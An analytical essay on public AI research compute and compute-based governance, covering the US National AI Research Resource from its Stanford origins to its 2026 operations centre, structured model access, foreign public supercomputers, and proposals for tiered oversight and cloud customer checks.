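By April 2022, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane had argued that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the planned US scheme to supply academics with compute and data, should also provide access to pre-trained models. Training such models is expensive, but once they are trained, others can study or adapt them with much less compute.

Researchers would not receive copies of these models. They would use them through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. This is an example of structured access, in which a developer lets people use or study a model under controlled conditions without handing it over. Anderljung and colleagues described how it might work:

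1. NAIRR sets up a platform that connects researchers to models. It hosts some of them itself, while companies that want more control keep theirs on their own machines.
2. Researchers spend their NAIRR compute allowance on the models, wherever they are hosted.
3. The platform lets researchers do more than ask questions. They can compare several models, fine-tune them, and examine some of what happens inside.
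4. The platform restricts the riskiest models and watches for signs of misuse, such as requests for large amounts of political content.

The cost estimates behind the proposal are simple. A recent paper had tested GPT-3 for bias against Muslims. Anderljung and colleagues guessed that the researchers had sent fewer than 10,000 prompts of around 20 tokens each, and had received as many answers of about the same length. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, so the queries would have cost at most about:

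(10,000 × 20 + 10,000 × 20) ÷ 1,000 × $0.06 = $24

They used $100 as a cautious upper bound for one such study. About 4,700 people a year were completing AI doctorates at US universities, and if each took four years there would be around 19,000 students at any time. Five studies for every student would cost:

19,000 × 5 × $100 = $9.5 million

That was about the cost of training one model the size of Gopher, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2021 for an estimated $9.2 million. At $24 each, the same 95,000 studies would cost $2.3 million.

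This is a convincing argument that querying a model is cheap compared with training one. It does not show that $9.5 million would produce 95,000 studies, because the students' time would cost far more than the queries. It also weakens the case for spending public money on queries, since most research groups can afford $24. The more valuable part of the proposal is permission to study models more closely than ordinary customers can.

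Anderljung and colleagues recognised that getting that permission would probably be the hardest part. They suggested that companies might take part to win public trust or for payment, and that NAIRR could start with academics who wanted to share their own models. They also thought the government might require access to some of its own high-stakes models.

### What an interface cannot replace

Structured access serves two of the four uses in the 2020 report, the ones that involve testing an existing model. It does much less for open alternatives, and researchers cannot repeat a training run through an interface to check how much compute it took. To learn how different training data would have changed the model, they would have to train another one.

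The developer also decides what the interface allows. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that outsiders could in principle analyse a model's inner workings remotely without obtaining its weights, but somebody has to build that feature and choose to offer it. Safeguards can also block legitimate research, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model will write propaganda has to send much the same requests as a propagandist. If the company changes or withdraws the model, nobody else can repeat the study. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reported that there was still no standard procedure for giving researchers privileged access, and that nobody had settled how to share it fairly or who should watch for misuse.

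Models with published weights avoid some of these problems. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying or using it rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, about 3% of the conference's papers. Anderljung and colleagues expected companies to become more reluctant to let people download their models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, but other developers have published good models, some of which run on a single consumer GPU. A group with four GPUs can therefore study the inner workings of a fairly recent model, but not those of the leading commercial models whose makers' claims most need checking.

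### Researcher access in 2026

Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the schemes open to academic and non-profit researchers on 19 September 2026. Ten met her criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six, and the others were NAIRR's pilot programme and schemes at the University of Toronto, Stanford and a group of institutions in Connecticut. Some offered credits to spend on a company's models or on cloud computing, and others offered accounts or time on computers. Anthropic had announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups.

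This is far more than academics had in 2020, but much of it, such as Anthropic's team plan for scientists, is meant to help researchers use AI in their own subjects, which does not necessarily involve checking claims about the models. Companies also run most of the schemes, so access still depends on how well the companies do commercially, as Brundage and colleagues feared.

Lavinda found that nine of the ten schemes stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven did not report whether people used it or what resulted. For at least eight, the public terms did not make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by their university. This last figure is rougher than the others because she had AI models read the terms in two separate passes, and their readings often differed on this point.

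She also described her experience at a US university that she did not name. She had been awarded a 25-person workspace, but university policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked for permission to use the workspace with supervised students and only public or unrestricted information. Eighteen days later she had received only an automatic ticket. The company could already count the workspace as awarded, although her team did not yet have permission to use it. This is a single case over a short period, and the university may well have replied later.

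## The National Research Cloud

In March 2020, Etchemendy and Li proposed a National Research Cloud, which grew into the main public attempt to give American academics computing power for AI. The proposal covered government data as well as computers. Researchers might use records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to find ways of cutting the cost of care, or official weather data to forecast harvests. The cloud has since become the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the university research in the US. So far it is much smaller than its designers planned.

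### From Stanford to Congress

Etchemendy and Li, joint directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), first suggested a public cloud in October 2019. They then asked other universities about their computing needs, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021). By March 2020, 21 universities had joined Stanford in support. In their announcement for Stanford HAI that month, Etchemendy and Li pointed out that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena. They also wrote that the universities' leaders had signed a joint letter to the president and Congress, but that Stanford was holding it back because of the pandemic. According to later accounts, including one from Stanford, the letter was sent.

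In June 2020 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, together with a bipartisan group in the House. The bill would only have created a group of experts to plan a cloud. VentureBeat reported that more than 20 organisations backed the idea later that month, including Amazon's cloud division, Google, IBM and Nvidia, which all sold products that such a cloud might use. The non-profits Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI also supported it.

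Congress put the bill into the annual defence act. President Trump vetoed the act in December because he wanted it to repeal a law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, according to The Batch, a newsletter on AI. The White House and NSF appointed the task force that June. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from universities, government and private organisations, and included Li and Andrew Moore, a vice-president at Google's cloud division.

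Stanford had lobbied Congress for the act, as it disclosed in *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a detailed blueprint by Ho, King and colleagues that grew out of a Stanford Law School course. Russell Wald, one of the four main authors, had built the coalition behind the bill and lobbied for it himself. HAI, which commissioned the blueprint, was receiving money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. Stanford stated that donors were not involved in the research. The blueprint's figures favored building public machines over renting them from the cloud companies, the question that mattered most to those companies.

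### Renting or building

A government can give researchers credits to spend with commercial cloud companies, or it can pay a contractor to build a public supercomputer. Ho and colleagues compared the costs of these options using Summit, an IBM machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was the world's fastest when it was completed in 2018. It has 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. They estimated from the government's original request for bids that Summit cost about $192 million to build and maintain for five years. They then priced the same number of V100s on Amazon's cloud, with the 10% discount that one major university had negotiated.

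If researchers kept every chip busy all the time, renting would cost 7.5 times as much as building, or about $1.44 billion. Amazon's price before the discount would be $1.6 billion, so to match Summit the government would need a discount of:

1 − (192 ÷ 1,600) = 88%

Renting looks better when demand varies, because customers pay only for the hours they use. Ho and colleagues also priced a pattern in which researchers used all the chips for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and found that renting would still cost 2.8 times as much as building. This pattern favors renting, because 42 hours of use a week leaves the chips idle three quarters of the time. Ho and colleagues based it on an estimate that chips used for training are idle only 30% of the time. If rent is proportional to use, renting becomes cheaper only below about 15 hours of full use a week.

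Other institutions had made similar comparisons, which the blueprint collects:

| Comparison | Cost of owning | Cost of renting | Renting as a multiple of owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, constant use | $192 million | about $1.44 billion | 7.5 |
| Summit, 42 hours a week | $192 million | about $540 million | 2.8 |
| Virginia Tech | $15.5 million | $136.3 million | 8.8 |
| Indiana University | $10.1 million | $24.9 million | 2.5 |
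| Purdue University | | | 2.7 to 5.5, depending on the cloud company |
| Compute Canada | | | 4 to 10 |

However, the Summit estimate probably makes building look too cheap. As Ho and colleagues acknowledged, it may leave out costs other than hardware and maintenance, such as electricity, buildings and staff. Oak Ridge's computing centre asked for $225 million to operate all its systems in 2021. If running Summit cost an extra $100 million a year, the five-year total would be about $690 million.

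The estimate also assumes that Amazon's prices stay the same for five years. If they fell as fast as AI chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.5 a year, renting for five years of constant use would cost about $750 million. With both adjustments, renting and building would cost roughly the same. But Compute Canada, which provides computers to Canadian academics, found in 2016 that renting was at least four times as expensive as owning, even after counting the cost of operating its machines. Owning was probably cheaper for a busy national service, though the difference may have been much smaller than 7.5 times.

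Ho and colleagues recommended using both commercial clouds and a public supercomputer. A new supercomputer would take about two years to build, whereas the government could buy cloud credits almost at once, and many researchers already knew the cloud companies' software. The blueprint proposed expanding CloudBank, an NSF programme that already helped the agency's grant holders buy time from commercial clouds. Meanwhile, the government would try out a public machine to see whether it could make one as easy to use as the commercial clouds.

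### Users, data and ethics

The blueprint would have limited the cloud at first to people whom American universities allow to lead research projects, which covers most faculty members in every subject. Students could work on a professor's project but would not get their own allowance, since there were nearly 20 million of them. Ho and colleagues also left out start-ups, because the country had more than 31 million small businesses and companies could set up subsidiaries just to qualify. More importantly, they thought long-term research without an obvious commercial use needed help most.

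Every eligible researcher would get a basic amount of compute without competing for it, and those who needed more would apply. Compute Canada already worked this way. In 2021, its 80 volunteer reviewers, with help from technical staff, took about five months to assess some 650 applications for larger amounts. NSF needed nearly 240,000 reviews a year for its ordinary grants, which suggests that reviewing every request for computing time would take a lot of work.

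Data was the harder half of the proposal. US agencies keep their records separately, partly because Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 out of concern about a national system for watching citizens. The act restricts how agencies share personal records with each other and generally forbids them to disclose such records without consent, with some exceptions, including one for statistical research. Ho and colleagues therefore advised against making the cloud a federal agency in its own right, and proposed several levels of access:

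- All users could work with data that the government already publishes.
- Researchers who wanted more sensitive data would apply for a particular project, and would need to meet stricter security requirements as the risk increased.
- They might study the most sensitive records only inside a "data safe room", a monitored online workspace.

The cloud would begin with data that carried little risk to privacy, such as satellite images. The government once charged about $600 per image from its Landsat satellites. It made the images free in 2008, and by one estimate they now bring $3 billion to $4 billion in economic benefits a year. To persuade agencies to share more data, the blueprint proposed letting those that contributed valuable data use the cloud's computers.

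Ho and colleagues proposed first putting the cloud under a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for a government agency. Placing such centres at the agencies that held the data would make the data easier to obtain. Once the cloud had its own computers and data from many agencies, a partnership of government, universities and technology companies would take over.

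The proposal opposed having officials review the ethics of every project. Jennifer King, one of its main authors, asked in an interview with Stanford HAI whether people would want a political appointee to decide if a researcher could study a contested topic. Researchers who asked for restricted data or extra compute would have to write a statement on the ethical effects of their work, and they could lose access after a serious violation. GovAI later proposed stricter safety conditions for large allocations.

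### The case for and against a public cloud

Supporters hoped a public cloud would change what AI researchers worked on as well as who could do the work. Companies already built most of the largest systems, so Ho and colleagues worried that research would follow the interests and data of large companies, in areas such as online advertising. They feared it would neglect work that had a public benefit or was decades away from commercial use. They also expected the cloud to help academics audit large models for bias and breaches of privacy.

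The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations that study the social effects of technology, advised the task force not to build the cloud. They argued that no institution independent of the large technology companies could provide enough computing in the short or medium term. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also owned the software and tools that researchers worked with. Renting from these companies would give them public money and make researchers more dependent on them, which would make the companies harder for governments to regulate. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in an interview for FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

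Their comment quoted Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. But Stanford's own blueprint, published the same month, recommended that the government try building one.

AI Now Institute and Data & Society also objected that more compute would not make AI accountable. The public would still have no say in whether companies or officials used a system, and a company could take a model that academics had trained on the public cloud and use it harmfully. Much of the best work on AI's harms came from lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups who did not need a supercomputer. The two organisations wanted NSF to spend the money instead on scholarships for underrepresented students, fellowships in federal agencies and public forums for communities that AI had harmed. They asked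 for a pause until the government had shown that it could protect the data. They also distrusted the argument that America needed the cloud to beat China, an argument companies were already using to resist regulation.

Ho and colleagues heard some of these objections before they finished, since people from both organisations attended a feedback session in August 2021. They conceded that the cloud would not stop power from concentrating in the technology industry, described it as "neither a tool of antitrust nor a certification body for ethical algorithms", and said those problems needed separate policies. They replied that the cloud would let more independent researchers investigate the harms of AI, and that public money for non-commercial research might prevent some of those harms. Their proposal for a public machine was partly an answer to the worry about cloud companies, although they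 pointed out that its hardware would also come from an industry with few suppliers.

The critics were too pessimistic about public computers. Oak Ridge already operated the Summit supercomputer, and Canadian universities ran national machines for about 16,000 researchers. A government could avoid renting from Amazon, Google or Microsoft if it was willing to wait and hire staff. The critics were more convincing about accountability, because an academic who finds a fault in a company's model cannot make the company correct it. CSET's 2022 survey of AI researchers also gives some support to their preference for spending on people. But scholarships would not help an academic who wanted to test a claim about a very large model and had no machine to run it on.

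### The task force's $2.6 billion plan

In May 2022 the NAIRR Task Force (2022) published an interim report that described NAIRR as a network of computers and data from many public and commercial providers, which researchers would reach through a single website. It proposed an ethics review for all the research, which was more than Stanford had wanted. In *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (2022), Stanford HAI replied that NAIRR should serve only universities for its first three years and invest in both rented and public machines.

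The NAIRR Task Force published its final plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. It would open NAIRR to non-profit organisations, start-ups and small businesses as well as universities. One federal agency would house the programme, a committee of officials from several agencies would set its direction, and an independent organisation would run it from day to day. Legally protected data would sit in a secure zone, separate from an open zone for ordinary research. The task force wanted enough capacity to support many users at once and machines powerful enough to train demanding models.

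The NAIRR Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computers, data, software and training | $2.25 billion, in three rounds of $750 million |
| Day-to-day operation | $55 million to $65 million a year |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year |

New investment would come every two years, and each set of resources would last for six. This was partly an answer to Etchemendy's worry about obsolete machines, because a third of the equipment would always be fairly new.

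The plan would have cost an average of about $433 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending the same amount about every four days.

### The pilot programme

The task force had suggested a pilot that could start while Congress considered the full plan, and NSF launched one in January 2024. The pilot connected researchers with computing platforms, datasets, software and models from government agencies and from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Sarah Myers West, by then co-executive director of AI Now, repeated the organisation's doubts in an interview for Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

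The pilot grew quickly. It had made more than 150 awards by the time of a 2025 House hearing, according to NYU Tandon's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*, and had served more than 400 research teams by that September (Tech Brew, 2025). By mid-2026 it had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). These totals are not strictly comparable, since the first counts awards, the second counts research teams, and the third includes educators. NSF reports more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private partners.

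It is much harder to judge whether the pilot had enough compute for the people who wanted it. NSF believes the pilot demonstrated demand for a national programme, but its announcement of the next stage does not give the number of applicants or the amount of compute that successful ones received. The 900 teams could have received large or small allocations, and small ones would do little to help researchers scrutinise the largest models.

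The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now turning it into a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas centre, had served on the task force. The operations centre will run the website, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply computers and data.

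The award averages $7 million a year, compared with the $55 million to $65 million the task force had budgeted for operations. It pays for coordination, so NAIRR depends on other programmes and on companies for computers. Some of the computing power will come from NSF's separately funded supercomputers, including a large new facility in Texas. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI computing hubs, which will work with the operations centre. Both amounts are far below the $2.25 billion the task force wanted for resources.

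Congress has been slower than NSF. The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. A Senate committee approved one version in 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the House version in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). Tech Brew reported that it had not passed by September 2025, despite support from both parties and a favourable mention in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Another Senate bill, S. 4441, would place NAIRR within NSF and require it to be running within a year of enactment, according to a summary on Congress Docket. Without such a law, the current programme depends on NSF's own decisions and budget, and a future director could shrink or close it.

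The argument about China was also still being made in 2025, when Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told the House hearing that the United States could not compete with China without NAIRR. AI Now predicted a large subsidy, but the sums NSF has announced are too small to make much difference to Amazon or Microsoft. AI Now's prediction that researchers would depend on the companies has proved more accurate, because NAIRR's private partners supply much of what it can offer and choose what to contribute.

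### Public compute in other countries

Several governments have relied more on public machines. At the time of the blueprint, Compute Canada ran five large systems at research universities. Any academic qualified to lead a project could use them for free, and most found the basic allowance sufficient. Total demand still far exceeded capacity, evidently because a minority of projects needed so much computing power. In 2018 Compute Canada estimated that it needed about 90 million Canadian dollars a year for five years to catch up, compared with the 61 million it requested for that year's running costs.

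Japan spent about $1 billion over six years on Fugaku, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020. Its managers chose projects by competition instead of giving every academic an allowance, and they selected 74 for full-scale use in the 2021 financial year. Researchers used it during the pandemic to study how masks affect the spread of droplets.

Britain opened HECToR, a national supercomputer for researchers, in 2007 at a cost of $118 million. It served nearly 2,500 people from more than 250 organisations. The government's newer AI Research Resource, announced in 2023, uses supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge. The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. Like NAIRR, the AI Research Resource and EuroHPC give researchers access to machines they could not afford, but they rely more on public ownership and less on credits from cloud companies.

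Publicly owned supercomputers still depend on American suppliers, however. Britain's AI supercomputers use chips from Nvidia and Intel, and the largest EuroHPC machines use chips from Nvidia and AMD. Fugaku is an exception, with more than 150,000 processors that Fujitsu designed.

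## Rules that tighten as computing power grows

A government that gives researchers computing power can attach conditions to it. Between 2021 and 2023, a few researchers in Britain proposed making these conditions stricter as the amount grows. A student with one chip would face almost no rules, while a group that wanted hundreds of chips for months would have to explain its plans and accept outside checks. Governments could apply the same principle to companies that buy or rent chips themselves.

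### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, gave the fullest defence of the idea. They wrote on behalf of GovAI to the task force planning NAIRR. They argued that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and that a more capable model can do more good or harm because people can put it to more uses. The compute a project requests should therefore roughly indicate how much care the project needs, before there is a model to test.

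Scaling laws show that compute is a good guide to capability among models of the same kind and age. Better data also improves a model, but Heim and Anderljung pointed out that there is no agreed measure of data quality, so a regulator could not easily use it. Compute is a much worse guide across different kinds of model. AlphaFold 2 needed a tiny fraction of the compute of a leading language model, so Heim and Anderljung suggested different thresholds for different fields. Compute is also a worse guide over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of FLOP.

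The link between capability and harm is even weaker. In *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to a British government review, Heim and Anderljung (2022) described scientists who told their drug-discovery AI system to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It found several that it predicted would be more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents. Reversing the goal made the system dangerous without requiring a larger model.

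A model's intended use is not a sufficient guide either, since general models have uses that their developers do not foresee. GovAI's comment to the NAIRR task force therefore treated compute as one test among several, and suggested stricter requirements for sensitive fields such as health care and biometric identification. That design seems right to me, because compute can be used to identify projects that deserve a closer look, but a small project is not necessarily safe.

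A regulator could instead test finished models directly. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 does this for cyber capability. It invites developers of sufficiently capable models to give the government early access voluntarily, and it bars any interpretation of this as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). Testing measures danger more directly than compute does, but only once a model exists. A compute threshold also gives developers a number to plan around. Under the order, they may find it hard to tell in advance whether a model will qualify, because the benchmarking process is classified, according to the law firm Linklaters.

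### Declarations and spot checks

In an unpublished paper, Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposed what he called sliding scale regulation. The more compute an organisation had access to, the more rules and checks it would face. Organisations with large amounts would have to report what they were using it for. False reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks. Anderljung summarised the paper in his and Carlier's 2021 list of research ideas.

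Avin's scheme counts the compute an organisation can use, whereas most later laws count the compute used to train a single model. It would therefore also cover experiments and the running of finished models, which training thresholds leave out. Unless the regulator counted only AI chips, it would also cover many organisations that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

Spot checks work only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a company would gain $5 million by hiding a project, and the regulator checks one declaration in 20. To make lying unprofitable on average, the penalty has to exceed $100 million if every check uncovers the truth, or $200 million if only half do. Checks might often fail, because an inspector visiting a data centre cannot see which model the chips are training. The inspector would need reliable logs or signed records from the chips.

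Anderljung guessed that governments should start with small, clear cases that set good precedents. They could add more comprehensive rules as they learned more and as the reasons for those rules became more widely accepted.

### Conditions on public compute

GovAI's version, in its comment to the NAIRR task force, needed no new criminal law because researchers who disliked the conditions could turn down the compute. NAIRR would have to choose between projects anyway, since it would never have enough compute for everyone. Heim and Anderljung wanted it to consider how responsibly researchers worked, as well as scientific merit and practicality. They also proposed tiered access to compute, as the task force had already recommended for sensitive data.

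They sketched the two ends of the scale:

| Stage | Small allocation | Large allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | A description of the planned use and a signed code of conduct | Extended review, and adherence to the risk management framework that NIST was then preparing |
| During the project | Spot checks that the compute is going to the stated purpose | Outside audits or red-team exercises, and work to make the model accurate, fair and robust |
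| Release | No special requirements | An agreed policy on publication and use, and perhaps access only through a monitored API |

Another possibility for large projects was to let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for any flaws they found. The comment left the middle of the scale blank and gave no thresholds in FLOP. It suggested starting from a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of the best current systems, because researchers commonly reported that figure.

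One problem with a threshold of this kind is that an allocation has to cover experiments as well as the final run. Heim and Anderljung acknowledged that the final run is only a lower bound on the compute a project needs. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used about 5.6 times as much H100 time in total as it used for the final runs. If NAIRR compared whole allocations with other developers' final runs, it would review much smaller models than it intended.

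The other problem is that a threshold defined relative to the frontier rises with it. At the current rate of growth, a threshold set at 1% of the frontier would rise about 25-fold in two years. A project that needs extended review today might then need only a signed code of conduct, even though its model would be just as capable. A rising threshold suits dangers that appear first in the most advanced models, but not those that begin at a fixed level of capability.

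### Checks by cloud companies

Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that cloud companies could help prevent misuse of AI, since one company serves many customers. Cloud companies already had acceptable use policies and "know your customer" (KYC) checks, a practice borrowed from banking in which a supplier establishes who its customers are. The 2020 report proposed extending both to AI and setting up a forum where companies could compare ways of detecting abuse.

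Anderljung extended this idea a year later, suggesting that cloud companies might work out how much compute each customer had, cap it, and look for illicit uses. He thought giving these companies some responsibility early would encourage them to build the necessary systems, and that small steps could make later measures easier. Regulators might also ask the companies to help enforce laws against phishing or deepfake pornography. But those abuses need little compute, so a rule that tightened with scale would mostly not apply to them.

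*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) set out a more detailed design. The scheme would apply only to cloud services with enough AI chips of the right type to exceed a compute threshold. The provider would verify the customer's identity, find out who ultimately owned it, and keep records. If the government later made safety or cybersecurity standards compulsory, the provider could check that a customer met them before granting access.

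A cloud company sees only the compute that a customer rents from it. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, a customer could rent 4,000 from each of three companies, and none of them would notice that it had passed the threshold. The companies would have to pool their records to prevent this, which would give competitors a detailed view of each other's business. Training one model across three clouds is harder than training it in one, but a customer could easily split experiments between clouds or run finished models on all three.

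### One project under each scheme

A hypothetical university group wants to train an open language model for less widely spoken languages. The final run will take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 took, or about 250,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed. If the group experiments as much as the Allen Institute did, it will need about 1.4 million chip-hours in total, or 500 chips for nearly four months.

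Under Avin's scheme, the university declares the project to a regulator. An inspector may later compare the declaration with the cluster's logs. If a member of the group has used a third of the computing time to train something else and the university has concealed it, the university has broken the law, even if the other model is harmless. Reporting alone would not give the regulator a reason to refuse the project at the start, though the stricter controls for projects that use more computing power might.

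Under GovAI's scheme, the result depends on whether NAIRR counts only the final training run or the whole allocation. Suppose the upper tier begins at 0.1% of the compute used to train Grok 4, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The final run is below that threshold, but the whole allocation, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, is about four times the threshold. If NAIRR counts the allocation, the group faces extended review and perhaps an outside audit. It may also have to offer the model through an API instead of publishing the weights, which would defeat much of the purpose of an open model.

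If NAIRR gives the group credits for a commercial cloud, the cloud company checks that the customer is a real university and identifies who controls it. This is quick, and the company has no reason to judge the research. It could suspend the account if it found a breach of its terms. But the identity check would not stop a student from using the university's account to build malware, because the customer is who it claims to be. If the group worked on a public supercomputer, no cloud company would be involved.

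Customer checks work best for stopping known bad customers, while declarations and reviews are better at catching risky projects by respectable ones. A government that wanted to catch both would need some combination of these measures.

### Privacy, cost and the case of Parler

Anderljung listed several objections to giving cloud companies more responsibility, including privacy. Identity checks reveal little beyond what a company already has in its billing records, but monitoring what customers compute could expose medical records or trade secrets. Monitoring also conflicts with confidential computing, because a company that sells this protection cannot inspect everything its customers do. Attestation might still let customers prove selected facts about their work.

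He also worried that cloud companies would resent the new duties and resist later ones. The US government did meet resistance when it proposed customer checks in 2024. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) complained that the proposal's definition of the services it covered lacked "a coherent and rational scope", and that companies could not tell what a compliant programme would involve. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little about the threat, nearly a decade after declaring an emergency over cyberattacks. The coalition's members had an interest in avoiding the work, but both complaints would be easier to answer if a rule covered only very large AI clusters.

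Overregulation could also slow AI development in the country that adopted it. An identity check would cause little delay, but a full review could take months, as Compute Canada's scientific reviews did.

Anderljung seems to have taken most seriously the objection that customers would move to less strict providers. His example was Parler, a social network that some people used to organise the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon's cloud division stopped serving Parler, citing its terms of service, and other companies followed. Parler was offline for only about a month before it found a new host, SkySilk. Anderljung thought that with more money and expertise it could have returned much sooner, for example by setting up its own servers. He feared that strict companies would create a market for lax ones, which might be harder to govern, and saw this as a reason for countries to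 coordinate.

Parler is an imperfect guide to what an AI developer would do. A social network can run on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips in one place or a few. A developer that lost its supplier probably could not replace it in a month. But smaller AI projects are more like Parler, and the growth of neoclouds has given them more suppliers to choose from. Customer checks are likely to work best on the largest customers, because they have the fewest alternatives.

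### Cloud companies or chip makers

A government could put the duties on chip makers instead of cloud companies. Anderljung saw advantages to each option. Cloud companies know more about how their customers use compute and can cut off their access. There are fewer chip makers, and he thought they were more likely to supply the riskiest users, since organisations that need vast amounts of compute often own their hardware.

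That last point has proved only partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a rule for cloud companies would reach them. It would do little about Google or Meta, which own large numbers of chips and would be checking themselves. Google also supplies compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor that might reasonably object if it had to let Google investigate what it was training.

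A chip maker, by contrast, knows who bought a chip but normally doesn't learn who uses it or for what, and the buyer may rent it out or resell it. Location checks like those Nvidia plans to require from foreign neoclouds show where a chip is, but not who has rented it. The cloud company is therefore the more natural place to start for a rule that tightens with a customer's compute, and the chip maker's sales records can help check how many chips the cloud company has.

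### Two appeals to the British government

In August 2022 GovAI made the same case in Britain, where an independent panel was reviewing the country's need for compute. Heim and Anderljung recommended tiered access if the panel proposed a compute fund. They also predicted that regulation in general would start to scale with the capabilities of AI systems in the coming decades, and that compute could become a particularly important factor in deciding how heavy the regulatory burden should be.

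The panel reported in 2023 and proposed an AI Research Resource for the UK, but it did not take up the conditions. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, called this "a significant missed opportunity". The review acknowledged that compute-intensive AI posed new risks, but gave them one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. The five signatories included Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, so most of the people behind the earlier proposals were now making them together. They asked the government to explore four things:

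- Tiered access to the AI Research Resource, with larger amounts of compute requiring proof of responsible use or outside scrutiny.
- A duty on AI companies to report training runs above a very high threshold, and possibly to apply for a licence in future. A voluntary pilot could come first.
- KYC checks by compute providers on customers who use very large amounts for AI. Providers might compare customers with blacklists, or investigate whether their compute was helping someone to abuse human rights.
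- Access for academics to large models that companies had already trained, through an API.

The last request, which GovAI had already made of NAIRR, would spare academics the cost of hardware but would not itself tighten any rule. Just running BLOOM took more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and Heim and Anderljung noted that a suitable Nvidia system had cost over $199,000 at its release.

Whittlestone and colleagues expected the customer checks to affect only a few customers, and argued that most economically useful computing would be unregulated. These claims were plausible in 2023 for a threshold near the frontier. They would become less plausible if the government left the threshold unchanged while training runs kept growing.

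### What exists in late 2026

Reporting by developers has made the most progress. The EU has something close to a two-step sliding scale, in which most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents and those above a compute threshold have further duties. California and New York have also put compute thresholds into law. Avin's scheme would count the compute an organisation holds, which none of these laws does. The nearest American equivalent was Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required owners of large computing clusters to report them.

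The US proposal for general cloud customer checks has stalled. It began with an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, however little compute they rented. A company would also have to report any deal with a foreign customer that it knew could lead to a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Awareness of a high probability would count as knowledge, so a company could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate.

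Public comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no later step. The duty to report AI training came from Executive Order 14110. After revoking that order, Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action under it that conflicted with his new policy, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The identity checks come from his own 2021 order, so the Commerce Department may still have a basis for reviving them.

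In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced a milder measure in Congress, the Cloud Security Act. It would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS.

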